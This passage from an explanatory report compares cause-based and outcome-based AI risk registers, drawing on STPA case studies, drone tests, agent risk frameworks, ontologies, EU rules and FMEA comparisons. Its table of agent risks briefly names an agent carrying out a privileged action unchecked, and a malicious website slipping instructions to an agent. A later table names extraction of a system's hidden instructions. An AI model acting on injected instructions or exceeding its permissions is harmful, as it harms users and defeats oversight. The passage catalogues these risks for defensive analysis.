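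STPA starts with the harms on an outcome-based register and ends with causes that somebody can remove, so it offers little support for dismissing either approach. It is an argument against registers that stop at the harm and against lists of causes that no one connects to a harm.

### A warning system for sepsis

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to three AI systems. One is a linear regression model from the Netherlands that estimates how likely a preterm infant is to develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model is meant to alert clinicians before they suspect sepsis so that they can test and treat earlier, but a clinician makes the final decision.

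The analysis begins with four losses: an infant's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the physician's reputation, and a breach of patients' privacy. The hazards include a model that performs worse than required, a model whose output nobody can interpret, and a clinician who misdiagnoses the infant.

Rismani and colleagues then drew separate control diagrams for data collection, model development and use on the ward. In the ward diagram, the model's position depends on hospital policy. If physicians may ignore an alarm, it is feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the model constrains their decisions and belongs above them. Anyone drawing the diagram has to find out which policy applies, and the answer affects who is responsible for a wrong test.

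The paper gives examples of unsafe control actions but no full table, so this table applies the handbook's four types as an illustration. The last row uses close observation, which has a duration, because ordering a blood test is a single act.

| Type | Unsafe control action | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The clinician orders no test for an infant with sepsis | Treatment starts too late or never |
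| Wrongly given | The clinician orders a test for a healthy infant | Needless blood loss, and less time for others |
| Mistimed | The clinician orders the test hours after the alarm | The infection gets worse in the meantime |
| Wrong duration | Staff stop observing the infant closely too soon | They miss symptoms that appear later |

The last step is to work out why these things would happen. Rismani and colleagues suggest that a clinician may not understand the reason for an alarm and order the wrong test as a result. Staff could also have learned to ignore the system after a run of false alarms.

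In another of their examples, the fault arises long before any infant is on the ward. The data team might choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis. A model trained on these variables could do well in testing yet raise the alarm only when the doctor is already worried, which defeats its purpose. An accuracy figure would not reveal this fault, but an analyst could find it by asking why an alarm might come too late. The remedy is to change the training data, as it would be for someone managing root causes.

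### Insulin, storyboards and four students

The second system is a reinforcement learning program under development in Canada that adjusts insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. No person approves each dose, so the program and the pump are both controllers. The losses include death, injury, and loss of the patient's comfort or autonomy. In one unsafe control action, an ordinary hardware problem keeps the pump from releasing enough insulin when the patient needs it.

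The third system generates images from text, and artists use it to plan videos. The losses include creativity, diversity and accessibility. Rismani and colleagues interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15 for this system. They found a missing feedback loop between the people who create a dataset and the people who later train a model on it. They also describe how a responsible-AI analyst having too little time to review the data before launch could lead to a badly designed safety filter. Someone examining the finished model could easily miss both of these process faults.

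Rismani and colleagues drew on the three cases to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems) for people without training in safety engineering. Analysts who follow it use existing taxonomies of AI harm when listing losses, so a catalogue of outcomes becomes an input to STPA. Four graduate students from a responsible-AI course tried an early draft, and their comments made the wording clearer.

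Such a small trial can show whether people understand the instructions, but not whether the instructions help them find more dangers. The case studies have similar limits. The sepsis analysis relied mainly on a published paper and a preliminary meeting with the project's developer and data scientist. Rismani and colleagues identified the method's benefits by reflecting on their own analyses, and they don't report that any of the three projects changed its system as a result.

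### When the controller is a trained policy

The insulin program exposes a difficulty in STPA's second step. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The result is a policy, often a neural network that turns observations directly into actions, and analysts can't divide it into separate controllers with labelled commands. Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, keep the first step and change most of the others:

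| Step | Standard STPA | RL-STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Model of the system | A diagram of controllers and feedback | Phases of the mission that engineers can test separately |
| Unsafe control actions | Commands from each controller | The trained policy's actions in each phase |
| Loss scenarios | Reasoning about the diagram | Simulated runs with wind, sensor noise or delays |
| Use of the results | Safety requirements | Limits on use, and changes to training followed by new tests |

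They tried the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. After 20 million training steps, they tested how often it got past an obstacle:

| Wind | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

A cluster of three trees reduced the rate to 90% even without wind. The recorded flight paths showed that the drone often steered away too weakly, and in medium wind sometimes too strongly. Senczyszyn and colleagues traced this to training conditions that varied too little. They added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles and training stages with increasing wind, but they don't report how the retrained drone performed.

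The paper's results don't support its view that the original drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 m/s. Even in still air, the drone came closer than 0.25 metres to the tree, which the analysis had defined as a hazard. A 95% success rate means one failure in 20. The baseline test had only 20 flights, so even a perfect score is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as about 14%.

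RL-STPA gives engineers failure rates for particular conditions, which the standard method does not. But it replaces the control diagram with mission phases, which leaves out the operator who decides whether to fly in a rising wind and the manager who wants the package delivered. Engineers would still need the control diagram to examine those decisions. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including that the tests miss rare cases, that simulated flight differs from real flight, and that correlations between wind and failure don't explain the network's decisions.

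### Time, boundaries and priorities

Critics of STPA complain that it is slow. Rismani and colleagues agree that it takes expertise and time, and warn that companies short of either may not adopt it. But the *STPA Handbook* claims that STPA has cost much less than traditional methods and found everything they found and more. The developers of STPA wrote the handbook, however, and it gives no figures for the time saved. Only experiments that compare STPA with methods such as FMEA can settle this.

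The results also depend on where the analyst draws the system's boundary. In the sepsis case, an analysis confined to the ward would cover the clinician's response to an alarm but not the data team's choice of variables. A wider boundary would include both but still leave out the hospital's staffing budget, even though budget cuts contributed heavily to the Bhopal disaster.

The STPA handbook advises drawing the system boundary around the parts over which designers have some control. This resembles a habit Leveson criticises in accident investigators, who stop at the first cause they feel able to fix. STPA also needs stopping rules, but its analysts state theirs at the start, when a reviewer can still object. They also examine every controller inside the boundary instead of following one chain of causes until they find somebody to blame.

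The number of results is a more practical problem. Suppose an analysis has nine diagrams, as Rismani and colleagues' three cases did together, with five control actions in each. The four types give 180 possible unsafe actions. If half of them are dangerous and each has three loss scenarios, the team has 270 scenarios to address. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, acknowledges that new users can get stuck at this stage and proposes a formal structure that would also help reviewers find gaps.

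According to the handbook, ranking is easy because every result traces back to a loss, and people can rank the losses. That works if some scenarios lead to death and others to wasted time, but it helps less in the sepsis case, where many scenarios end with a dead or injured infant. STPA's basic steps consider what could happen in the worst conditions, not how likely it is. A 2023 guide from VTT, a Finnish research institute, treats setting priorities as an extension to the method. A team with 270 scenarios and money for 20 repairs therefore still needs estimates of likelihood, which are uncertain for AI. Tests like those on the drone can supply some of these estimates, at least for conditions that engineers can simulate.

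### How much of the dispute is about words

Much of Cook's criticism depends on "root" meaning a single, deepest cause, and many accident investigators don't use the word that way. *How to perform a root cause analysis for workup and future prevention*, a review for medical staff, describes searching for several root causes and contributing factors, and looking beyond human error to problems in the system. Cook's description of accidents is compatible with this method, though whether the method has prevented much harm in hospitals is a separate question.

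Leveson also uses the term "root cause" when it supports the argument. A similar leak had occurred at Bhopal a year before the disaster, and Leveson writes that nobody identified or fixed its "true root causes". Leveson's complaint is that the search for causes ended too early, which anyone who manages risk by root cause could accept.

The Siemens framework isn't designed to find a single cause either, and its list covers all three suspected faults in the pedestrian detector, but the list has no way to show how they combine. Skewed images make the detector worse at finding children, the engineers don't notice because the average score is good, and if nobody reports near misses to the data team, the next set of images will be skewed too. An STPA diagram would show the missing report as an absent feedback arrow. On an accident form with one box for "root cause", an investigator would have to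 choose among the three, and would probably choose "skewed images" because it is the easiest to fix.

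## Registers that link causes to outcomes

An investigator can record all three faults if the form has room for them. Some designers of AI risk registers go further and want each entry to record the path from a cause to a harm, so that engineers can see what to repair and managers can see why it matters. An FMEA row already does this for one failure at a time. A linked register stores each cause and each harm once, then records which causes can lead to which harms.

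### The pedestrian detector as a linked table

Here is part of such a register for the self-driving car, with invented controls and owners:

| Cause | Life-cycle stage | Hazardous event | Harm | Control | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training images show few children | Data collection | The detector misses a child ahead | Injury to a child | Collect more images of children | Detectors miss children more often, but nobody has tested this cause | Data lead |
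| The network handles small figures badly | Modelling | The detector misses a child ahead | Injury to a child | Sharper camera; lower speed near schools | Plausible but untested | Perception lead |
| The loss function penalises false alarms more than misses | Modelling | The detector misses a person in poor light | Injury to a pedestrian | Change the weights and test again | None yet | Perception lead |
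| Engineers check only the average detection rate | Evaluation | The detector misses a child ahead | Injury to a child | No release without miss rates for each group | Signed test reports | Head of testing |
| Near misses don't reach the data team | Monitoring | An updated detector misses the same people as before | Injury to a pedestrian | Weekly report of near misses | Log of the reports | Fleet manager |

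The first two rows give rival explanations of the same event. Research has found that detectors miss more children than adults, but it supports neither explanation. An outcome-based register would record this gap, and a list of causes would record the shortage of images, but only the linked table shows that the connection between the two is still a guess. The fourth cause, checking only an average, differs from the others because it lets a bad detector onto the road rather than making the detector miss people.

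The links are many-to-many. Three causes in the table lead to a missed child, and the skewed images could affect the parking camera too. A spreadsheet handles this badly because it needs a row for every path. If any of 6 causes can lead to any of 3 events, and any event to any of 4 harms, there are 72 paths. A database that stores the links separately needs only 18 links from causes to events and 12 from events to harms. It also stores the severity of each harm once, so nobody can update it in one row and forget the others.

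The car maker can then ask questions that a flat list of harms can't answer without someone rereading every row:

- **A supplier finds a fault in a batch of images. Which harms does it affect?** The search starts at the cause and runs forward, and it finds the parking camera as well.
- **Which causes of injury to a child have no control?** The search runs backward from the harm.
- **Do the camera and the radar share a cause?** The search looks for any cause with links to misses by both detectors.
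- **Which links has nobody tested?** These are candidates for the next experiment.
- **Who has to act?** The data lead may own a cause while the safety department owns the injury, and neither may know about the other.

### Singapore's rule for each entry

The Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from Singapore's government technology agency, applies the idea to AI agents. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) explains that every entry in the framework's register must link three things. The entry starts from an element of the system, meaning a component, a design feature or a capability. It then passes through one of three failure modes: the agent fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or resource malfunctions. It ends in at least one of nine kinds of "hazard", which is the paper's word for the resulting impact and so means an outcome here.

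Their three sample entries show the pattern:

| Element | Failure mode | Risk | Kind of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managing files and data (capability) | The agent fails | It overwhelms a database with poor or repeated queries | Damage to applications and infrastructure |
| Searching the internet (capability) | An outsider manipulates the agent | A malicious website slips instructions to it | Any of the nine |
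| Tools (component) | A tool malfunctions | The tool carries out a privileged action without checking who asked | Failure of identity and access controls |

The framework has 20 elements, so the rule allows 20 × 3 × 9 = 540 combinations. Some make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in an agent's instructions. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that academic research or industry cases support, and their draft register has more than 50. This keeps the register manageable but excludes any risk that nobody has yet studied or reported.

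The impact score depends mainly on how an organisation uses the agent, and the likelihood score mainly on the failure mode. In one invented example, 38 risks apply to an agent that researches topics on the web. The company treats a risk as relevant if it scores at least 3 out of 5 for impact and 4 out of 5 for likelihood, which leaves 10 risks and 17 controls. For an agent that builds web apps, a more cautious company keeps 25 of 48 risks by lowering the likelihood threshold to 3. The first company's rule would exclude a risk with a likelihood of 3 even if its outcome were catastrophic.

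The rule also doesn't guarantee that an entry names a root cause. The agent is supposed to manage files, so listing file management as the source of a risk shows an engineer where to look but not what is wrong. Some entries in the draft do name fixable faults, including vague instructions and excessive permissions. Others, such as revealing personal data, are closer to outcomes. A team that wants to repair an agent, and not only restrict it, would have to add a field for the fault. Khoo and colleagues have not yet evaluated the framework in practice.

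### Attaching tests to the path

A register entry is easier to check if it says which test would reveal the problem. The Eticas taxonomy does this by attaching tests to "mechanisms", the ways in which a risk shows itself. Galdon Clavell and colleagues list four for the leakage of sensitive information:

| Mechanism | Do they have a test for it? |
|---|---|
| The model reveals data that somebody entered while using it | Yes |
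| The model reveals data that it memorised in training | Yes |
| One customer's data reaches another customer | Not yet |
| Somebody extracts the system's hidden instructions | Not yet |

The two gaps remain visible as empty slots, which would help the company whose chatbot answers questions about orders. One of its suspected causes, looking up the wrong customer's record, falls under the third mechanism. A good overall grade for "leakage" could hide that nobody had tested for that cause.

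These mechanisms are still not root causes. For example, a model may memorise data because engineers forgot to remove addresses from the training set or because they trained it on the same pages too many times. The one entry that Galdon Clavell and colleagues publish in full for unequal outcomes has no field for causes. It has a life-cycle stage, but this marks where the risk appears or where an auditor can best assess it, and the fault may have arisen much earlier.

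The paper discloses that Eticas sells AI audits, and this business limits what others can check. The company publishes 32 of its 70 risk subcategories but keeps private the mechanisms for most of them and the thresholds that turn test results into grades. Other auditors can therefore use its risk names but can reproduce only the worked examples.

### Links that a computer can follow

A company that records causes and harms as free text can't easily search them or combine them with a supplier's records. An ontology solves this by fixing the terms and the relations between them. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes two that work together. AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, provides the general structure, and VAIR, the Vocabulary of AI Risks, fills it with specific terms.

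AIRO links a risk source to a risk, then to a consequence and an impact. A consequence is the direct outcome that affects someone's objectives, while an impact is the effect on people, society or the environment. Unlike ISO 31000, AIRO can therefore record a pedestrian's injury separately from the lawsuit that may follow. A control can attach to any point on this path.

One of the paper's examples is an invented system that watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. The file describing it consists of short statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. In one, the system "has risk" inaccuracy for darker skin, and another lists bias testing as a control. A longer chain of statements might start with a shortage of darker-skinned faces in the training data and end with an instructor wrongly accusing a student of cheating.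 A program can search statements in this form and generate much of the documentation that EU law requires.

A second example, from Uber, shows why the path has to continue beyond the model. Uber used face recognition to check that the person driving was the registered driver. After two failed checks in a row, the driver could lose both the contract and the licences. Drivers from ethnic minorities reported that the system had failed to recognise them. A linked register can include both better training images, which might reduce the failures, and human review of each case, which would reduce the dismissals even if the model stayed the same.

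VAIR has 44 terms for risk sources but only 4 for consequences and 5 for impacts, so a company would probably have to add its own terms for harms. Golpayegani and colleagues don't claim that the vocabulary is complete, and they tested it on a few illustrative cases. Of 63 studies that cite the original AIRO paper, 22 reused the ontology, and 8 of 58 did so for VAIR. IBM's research division also built on AIRO for its own risk tools. This reuse shows that people find the structure convenient, but not that it made their registers more accurate.

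### What rules and standards ask for

Article 9 of the EU AI Act in effect requires providers of high-risk systems to consider both causes and outcomes, but it doesn't prescribe a table linking them. Providers must identify known and reasonably foreseeable outcomes, namely risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. They must first eliminate or reduce those risks through design and development, as far as this is technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and then provide information and training to the organisations that use the system. Providers need to know something about the causes of the risks to follow this order.

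An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 changed the dates for these duties, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Article 9 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as education and employment. For AI in regulated products, FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Article 9 doesn't cover every AI system. A chatbot that answers questions about orders is probably not high-risk, and cars come under separate EU vehicle rules.

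General-purpose models have their own rules, which already apply. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for these models, developers are meant to consider the sources of systemic risk as well as the harms. Ziosi and colleagues list the sources as a model's capabilities, its propensities (such as a tendency to invent facts), its affordances, and other factors such as its configuration and context. Like the companies' capability thresholds, most of these are conditions for a harm rather than faults to repair. For example, the same training that makes a model good at fixing software may also make it capable of offensive hacking.

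ISO/IEC 23894, a 2023 guidance standard on AI risk management, lists risk sources in its Annex B. They include a complex environment, a lack of transparency, hardware problems, problems in the system's life cycle, and technology that isn't ready for its intended use. Annex A lists objectives that an organisation may want to protect, such as fairness and safety. An organisation can draw on these lists for the causes and outcomes in its register, but it has to link them itself.

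CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard *AI Risk Management* (2026), prEN 18228, comes closest to requiring providers to trace risks from cause to outcome. It has a clause on identifying hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. One annex gives examples of each with the resulting harms, and another explains how the concepts relate. The draft follows product safety practice and excludes risks to the organisation. It requires providers to set criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify the levels.

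The text could still change. Germany's public comment period ended on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date. That date may slip, because the standards bodies have already missed two deadlines for the AI Act standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated this October, reports that only one of those standards, on quality management, had appeared. Unlike the Code of Practice, a published standard of this kind gives companies that follow it a legal presumption that they comply with the matching parts of the Act.

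The most direct legal requirements to examine causes apply after something has gone wrong. The Act defines a serious incident by its outcome: a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report the incident once it has established a causal link to the system or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must then investigate and correct the problem. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Under the Code of Practice, incident reports should also include a root cause analysis.

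Lawmakers postponed sections 1 to 3 of chapter III of the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is outside those sections, but they include the rules that decide which systems count as high-risk, so the Article 73 duty probably has little practical effect before December 2027. A provider that already keeps a linked register would at least start an investigation with a list of possible causes.

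### What the links cost

Someone has to keep the links correct. Suppose the car maker's register has 60 links and each takes 15 minutes to check. One review takes 15 hours, so reviewing the register after each of four retrainings a year takes 60 hours. A car maker can justify that time for a system that could kill someone. A company with 50 small AI tools would need 3,000 hours a year to do the same for all of them, so it should keep full paths only for its most severe outcomes.

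Links go wrong easily, even in a short document. Khoo and colleagues list the register numbers of the ten risks that remain for their web research agent. In the register printed with the paper, three of those numbers belong to choosing tools, operating a computer screen and using unfamiliar software interfaces, but according to the same example, the agent has none of these capabilities. The numbering probably changed during a revision. With the same mistake in a working register, engineers would install controls for the wrong risks.

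Many links are also guesses, and a path is less certain than any of its links. Suppose each of three links is 80% likely to be right: from the cause to the event, from the event to the harm, and from the control to the cause. If the errors are independent, all three are right only 51% of the time. Even correct links can form a false path when joined. For example, a shortage of night-time images can make the detector miss a person, and missing a person can lead to an accident involving a child walking to school in daylight, but the shortage doesn't cause that accident. To avoid this error, the analyst has to split "misses a person" into separate events for day and night.

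Simple links can also show that each of several causes can lead to an event, but not that two of them must occur together. This matters if Cook's account of accidents is right. The register would need something like a fault tree's AND gate to show that a system that detects children poorly reaches the road only if the engineers also check only its average performance. Without it, a manager might count two weak defences as two independent dangers.

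The table's tidiness may be the most serious problem, because readers can't tell measured links from invented ones if both look the same. Ziosi and colleagues pass on a similar warning about risk taxonomies, which can seem complete without any data behind them. Software makes this worse by producing polished documents from whatever people enter. Golpayegani and colleagues checked their ontologies for logical consistency, but a consistent file can still list the wrong fault as the cause of an injury.

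The third example shows that a control can exist but go mostly unused. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate whether a victim of domestic violence will be attacked again, and the score affects whether the victim gets protection. Officers can raise a score that seems too low, but an outside audit found that in most cases they accepted the system's score despite warning signs. A register that listed "officer can raise the score" as the control would have been accurate but misleading unless its evidence column also recorded how often officers did so.

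## Which approach finds more of the dangers

To test whether analysts miss fewer dangers by starting from causes or from outcomes, researchers would give two equally experienced groups the same system and the same number of hours. One group would look for faults and the other would list harms. The researchers would then keep an independent record of what went wrong over the next few years and count how much of it each group had foreseen. Without that record, they could only compare the two lists, which would not reveal dangers that both groups missed.

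None of the studies below meets all these conditions. Some include a record of real events but compare people with very different jobs. Others compare similar analysts working on the same system, but the only evidence for judging the results is the analysts' own lists.

### Developers, researchers and recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers and researchers write about with harms that have happened. The developers' risks come from 461,181 model cards, the descriptions that people publish with their models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no substantive content, mostly because the developer had not replaced the template's placeholder text. The remaining sections contained 37,401 mentions of risk, but only 2,863 distinct risks.

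Rao and colleagues took the researchers' view from an earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which had 967 entries. They took the harms from 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which contributors and volunteer editors compile from media reports. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to sort the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven domains. When they tested the model on the repository's own entries, it agreed with the human coders 83% of the time.

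| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' entries | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity, or system failures and limitations | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Human-computer interaction | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

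(The first row combines two domains, and its figure for researchers is what the other five leave over.)

Developers wrote mostly about what a model does badly, such as handling long texts, and seldom about how people might misuse it. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 15% of the incidents. The model card for one video generator lists the risk "outputs realistic faces" but doesn't connect it to fraud. In one case in the incident database, scammers used fake videos to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada.

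Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook malicious use and misinformation, but the evidence is much stronger for developers. Researchers gave malicious use 17% of their entries, not far below its 22% share of incidents. The gap in their coverage is clearer for misinformation.

These percentages measure how much attention each risk gets, not which risks were missed. A list with one good entry on fraud covers fraud, even if that entry is a small share of the list. The developers' figures also include duplicates. Each distinct risk appears about 13 times on average, probably because people who adapt an existing model often reuse its card.

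Developers' model cards list outcomes, such as discriminatory answers, as well as causes, and the researchers' MIT repository includes causes, such as competition between developers. Comparing developers with researchers is therefore not the same as comparing people who start from causes with people who start from outcomes. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, that people who describe a component tend to leave out what others will do with it.

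### What an incident record leaves out

Socioeconomic and environmental harms make up 18% of the researchers' entries but only 4% of the incidents, perhaps because a gradual harm, such as a decline in job quality, doesn't become news on a particular day the way a fake video of a politician does. Rao and colleagues accept this explanation and regard the researchers' concern as forward-looking. A model that gives slightly worse medical advice to some patients could also hurt many people without anyone reporting it.

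Ziosi and colleagues point out that past AI incidents can't represent events that haven't happened yet. Checking predictions against the incident database therefore can't distinguish an analyst who correctly predicts a new kind of accident from one who invents an impossible one.

Incident records also favour outcome-based lists, because news stories usually describe who got hurt and seldom which fault in the data or design was responsible. Skewed training data could have caused dozens of incidents, but a root-cause list that included it would get no credit because nobody could match the incidents to that cause.

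### FMEA against STPA

Engineering comparisons don't rely on press reports, because analysts examine the same system with different methods. They also come closer to comparing forward and backward analysis, since FMEA works forward from failures while STPA and fault trees work backward from an unwanted outcome.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, applied both methods to a collision avoidance system for cars. The system detects an obstacle with radar and a camera, warns the driver, and brakes if the driver doesn't react. One author had already analysed it with STPA. A second author, who hadn't seen the results, then carried out an FMEA from the same documents. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, and the authors later estimated that the two analyses took about the same time.

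Of the 22 STPA hazards, 11 had a counterpart in the FMEA, and 13 of the 21 FMEA hazards had one in the STPA. The matched counts differ because two broad STPA hazards each covered two narrower FMEA ones. (The paper's text gives 9 hazards as unique to STPA, but its table of matches shows 11.) Together the analysts found 30 distinct hazards, of which STPA missed 8 and FMEA missed 11.

Each analysis missed nontrivial dangers that the other found. Only the STPA included the car braking when nothing is in the way, which it reached by three routes. Only the FMEA included an attacker imitating a measuring device and a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking. So STPA did not find everything the older method found, contrary to the *STPA Handbook*'s claim. But each method had only one analyst, so the difference could come from the analysts rather than the methods.

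STPA did produce more detailed causes, including late and missing messages between components. For a wrong signal from the object detector, it listed a corrupted message, a delay, or a malfunctioning camera, radar or motion sensor, but not a detector that works as built and still misses children. Neither analyst found any hazard from human error. Sulaman and colleagues attribute this to the system having little human input, which is a weak explanation because the system warns a driver and waits for a reaction.

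Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, did more to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the person using it. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: train doors, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. For each system, the group had two hours of training and two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

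| Method | Average share of all listed requirements | Average time | Share per hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes | 22.9% |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes | 20.8% |
| Fault tree | 23.1% | 88 minutes | 15.8% |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", which normally means the proportion of all the dangers that a method finds. But the three averages add up to exactly 100%. That would happen if the combined total for the three lists counted duplicates separately. It would also happen if no two groups wrote the same requirement for a train door, which is hard to believe. The column is therefore best read as the relative length of each list, not as a measure of how much each group missed.

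On that reading, STPA's lists were 36% longer than FMEA's and took 23% more time, so STPA produced about 10% more items per hour. The sample is also smaller than it sounds, because each group handed in one list per system, leaving only three lists for each method.

STPA and fault trees both start from an outcome, yet they ranked first and last, with FMEA in between, so the direction of the analysis doesn't explain the ranking. STPA's standard questions about each command, such as whether it could come too late, may matter more. Sulaman and colleagues also credit these questions for the detail in their STPA results.

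### Two teams, one process

A difference between the lists from two methods means much less if teams using the same method also produce different lists. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) examined two FMEAs by separate teams at two hospitals in the same English health trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Each team listed 50 possible failures, and only 17 appeared on both lists.

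Shebl and colleagues then checked the lists against the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a type the teams had identified. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither of the two teams had listed despite lengthy discussions of how treatment with these drugs could go wrong.

With so few incidents, the true share that the teams could recognise might be anywhere from about 39% to 77%. The incidents also happened before the teams met, so the check tested whether people could list problems their own hospitals had already had, which should be easier than predicting new ones.

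Agreement was higher in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety* (Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake, 2021). Two teams of pharmacists each spent ten hours analysing how a Sri Lankan hospital dispenses medicines, and listed 48 and 42 possible failures. According to the text, 69 of these 90 were common to both teams, but the table includes only 24 shared failures, or about half of each list. Even that agreement is not very reassuring, because the teams may have shared many blind spots. The 13 participants worked in the same department and had attended the same safety workshop, and one researcher led all the meetings.

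*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) comes closest to a fair test. It studied a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Two groups, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, worked on the same day from the same diagram of the service's tasks. One group used a healthcare version of FMEA and listed 72 risks in six hours, including lunch. The other answered a structured series of "what if" questions and listed 61 in two hours. The FMEA group also had to score its risks, which took up part of the extra time.

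This table shows how much of each list had a full match on the other:

| System | What differed | Share of each list with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Car collision avoidance | Method and analyst | 50% (STPA) and 62% (FMEA) |
| Antibiotics in two hospitals | Team | 34% and 34% |
| Hospital dispensary | Team | 50% and 57% |
| Warfarin service | Method and team | 28% ("what if") and 22% (FMEA) |

The researchers judged matches by different standards, so small differences mean little. But the two antibiotic teams, which used the same method, agreed less than the two car analysts, who used different ones. The choice of analysts may therefore matter as much as the choice of method. The groups at the warfarin service disagreed about serious risks as well as minor ones. None of the 12 risks that the FMEA group rated highest had a full match on the other group's list, and 7 had no match at all.

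### Estimating what everyone missed

Overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many dangers are on neither. Biologists use the same idea to count animals. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If the lists have *a* and *b* entries and *m* in common, the estimated total is:

N ≈ *a* × *b* / *m*

Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and used a slightly corrected version of this formula. They estimated that the warfarin service had about 190 risks. The two groups had found about 110 between them, which would leave about 80 on neither list.

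The formula assumes that the groups worked independently and that every risk was equally easy to find. In practice, both groups tend to notice the obvious risks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. The formula also doesn't measure how serious the missing risks are.

A company can still use the calculation to check its own register. Suppose one team lists 20 risks for a customer service chatbot, another lists 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 30 risks, and the teams have found 25 of them. If only 3 were on both lists, the estimate would be 100, and the combined list of 32 would cover less than a third.

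Koessler and Schuett recommend risk taxonomies because they reduce blind spots, but warn that a taxonomy can seem complete when it is not, a warning that Ziosi and colleagues repeat. When a risk is very uncertain, Koessler and Schuett also recommend working backward from possible consequences with a fishbone diagram, which shows a consequence as the head and its causes as the bones leading to it. They think this method suits some AI risks but not those that come from complex interactions, such as competition between developers.

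Language models can suggest risks too. Rao and colleagues describe several such tools, including FarSight, which shows developers news about related incidents, and RiskRAG, which draws on model cards and the AI Incident Database. They recommend that future tools rely on recorded evidence rather than on a language model alone. That should reduce invented risks, but gaps in the records would still limit the tools. Few model cards mention fraud, for example. Two runs of one model would also be a poor substitute for two teams, because both runs would probably miss many of the same risks.

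### The boundary matters more than the starting point

Other sources, including root cause analyses of past incidents and interviews with staff, showed that the warfarin service's main problem was communication with other services, especially family doctors. Both workshop groups largely missed this because their diagram covered only the tasks that the service itself controlled. The FMEA group raised the question of whether patients understood their treatment, but set it aside because it didn't fit the procedure, and it never reached the final list.

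Model cards have a similar gap, since they describe the model and contain little about the fraudster who uses it. In both cases people drew a boundary around what they controlled and missed dangers outside it. Starting from harms makes this mistake less likely, because a team that asks who could get hurt has to think about people outside the system. But a hospital register could still list "patient harmed by the wrong dose" and omit the letter that never reached the family doctor.

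A team working on the pedestrian detector would probably think of children within minutes if it asked whom the car might hit. If it started from the Siemens entry on insufficient representation, it would look for rare cases in the training data, but it would still have to think of children as one of them. Neither approach has been properly tested. On the available evidence, the car maker would gain more from having two separate teams, with at least one person from outside the engineering department, than from choosing the better method for a single team.

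The finding that teams miss different things probably carries over to AI. The hospital staff knew their work well and could list its steps, but still overlooked common failures. Developers of general-purpose models have no fixed set of uses to go through, so their teams' lists of dangers may well agree even less.

STPA's small lead over FMEA is less likely to carry over to AI. The students analysed controllers with a short list of commands, such as opening a door or releasing a brake, rather than networks trained on data. People who analyse AI also have to consider deliberate misuse, which accounts for more than a fifth of the recorded incidents. A hospital team studying antibiotic doses has little reason to think about it.

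## Whether the causes of AI failures can be traced

A team has to know what causes a danger before it can remove the danger. People can nearly always think of a cause after an accident, but proving it is harder. Without proof, engineers may repair the wrong fault, and the danger then stays in place while the register lists it as solved.

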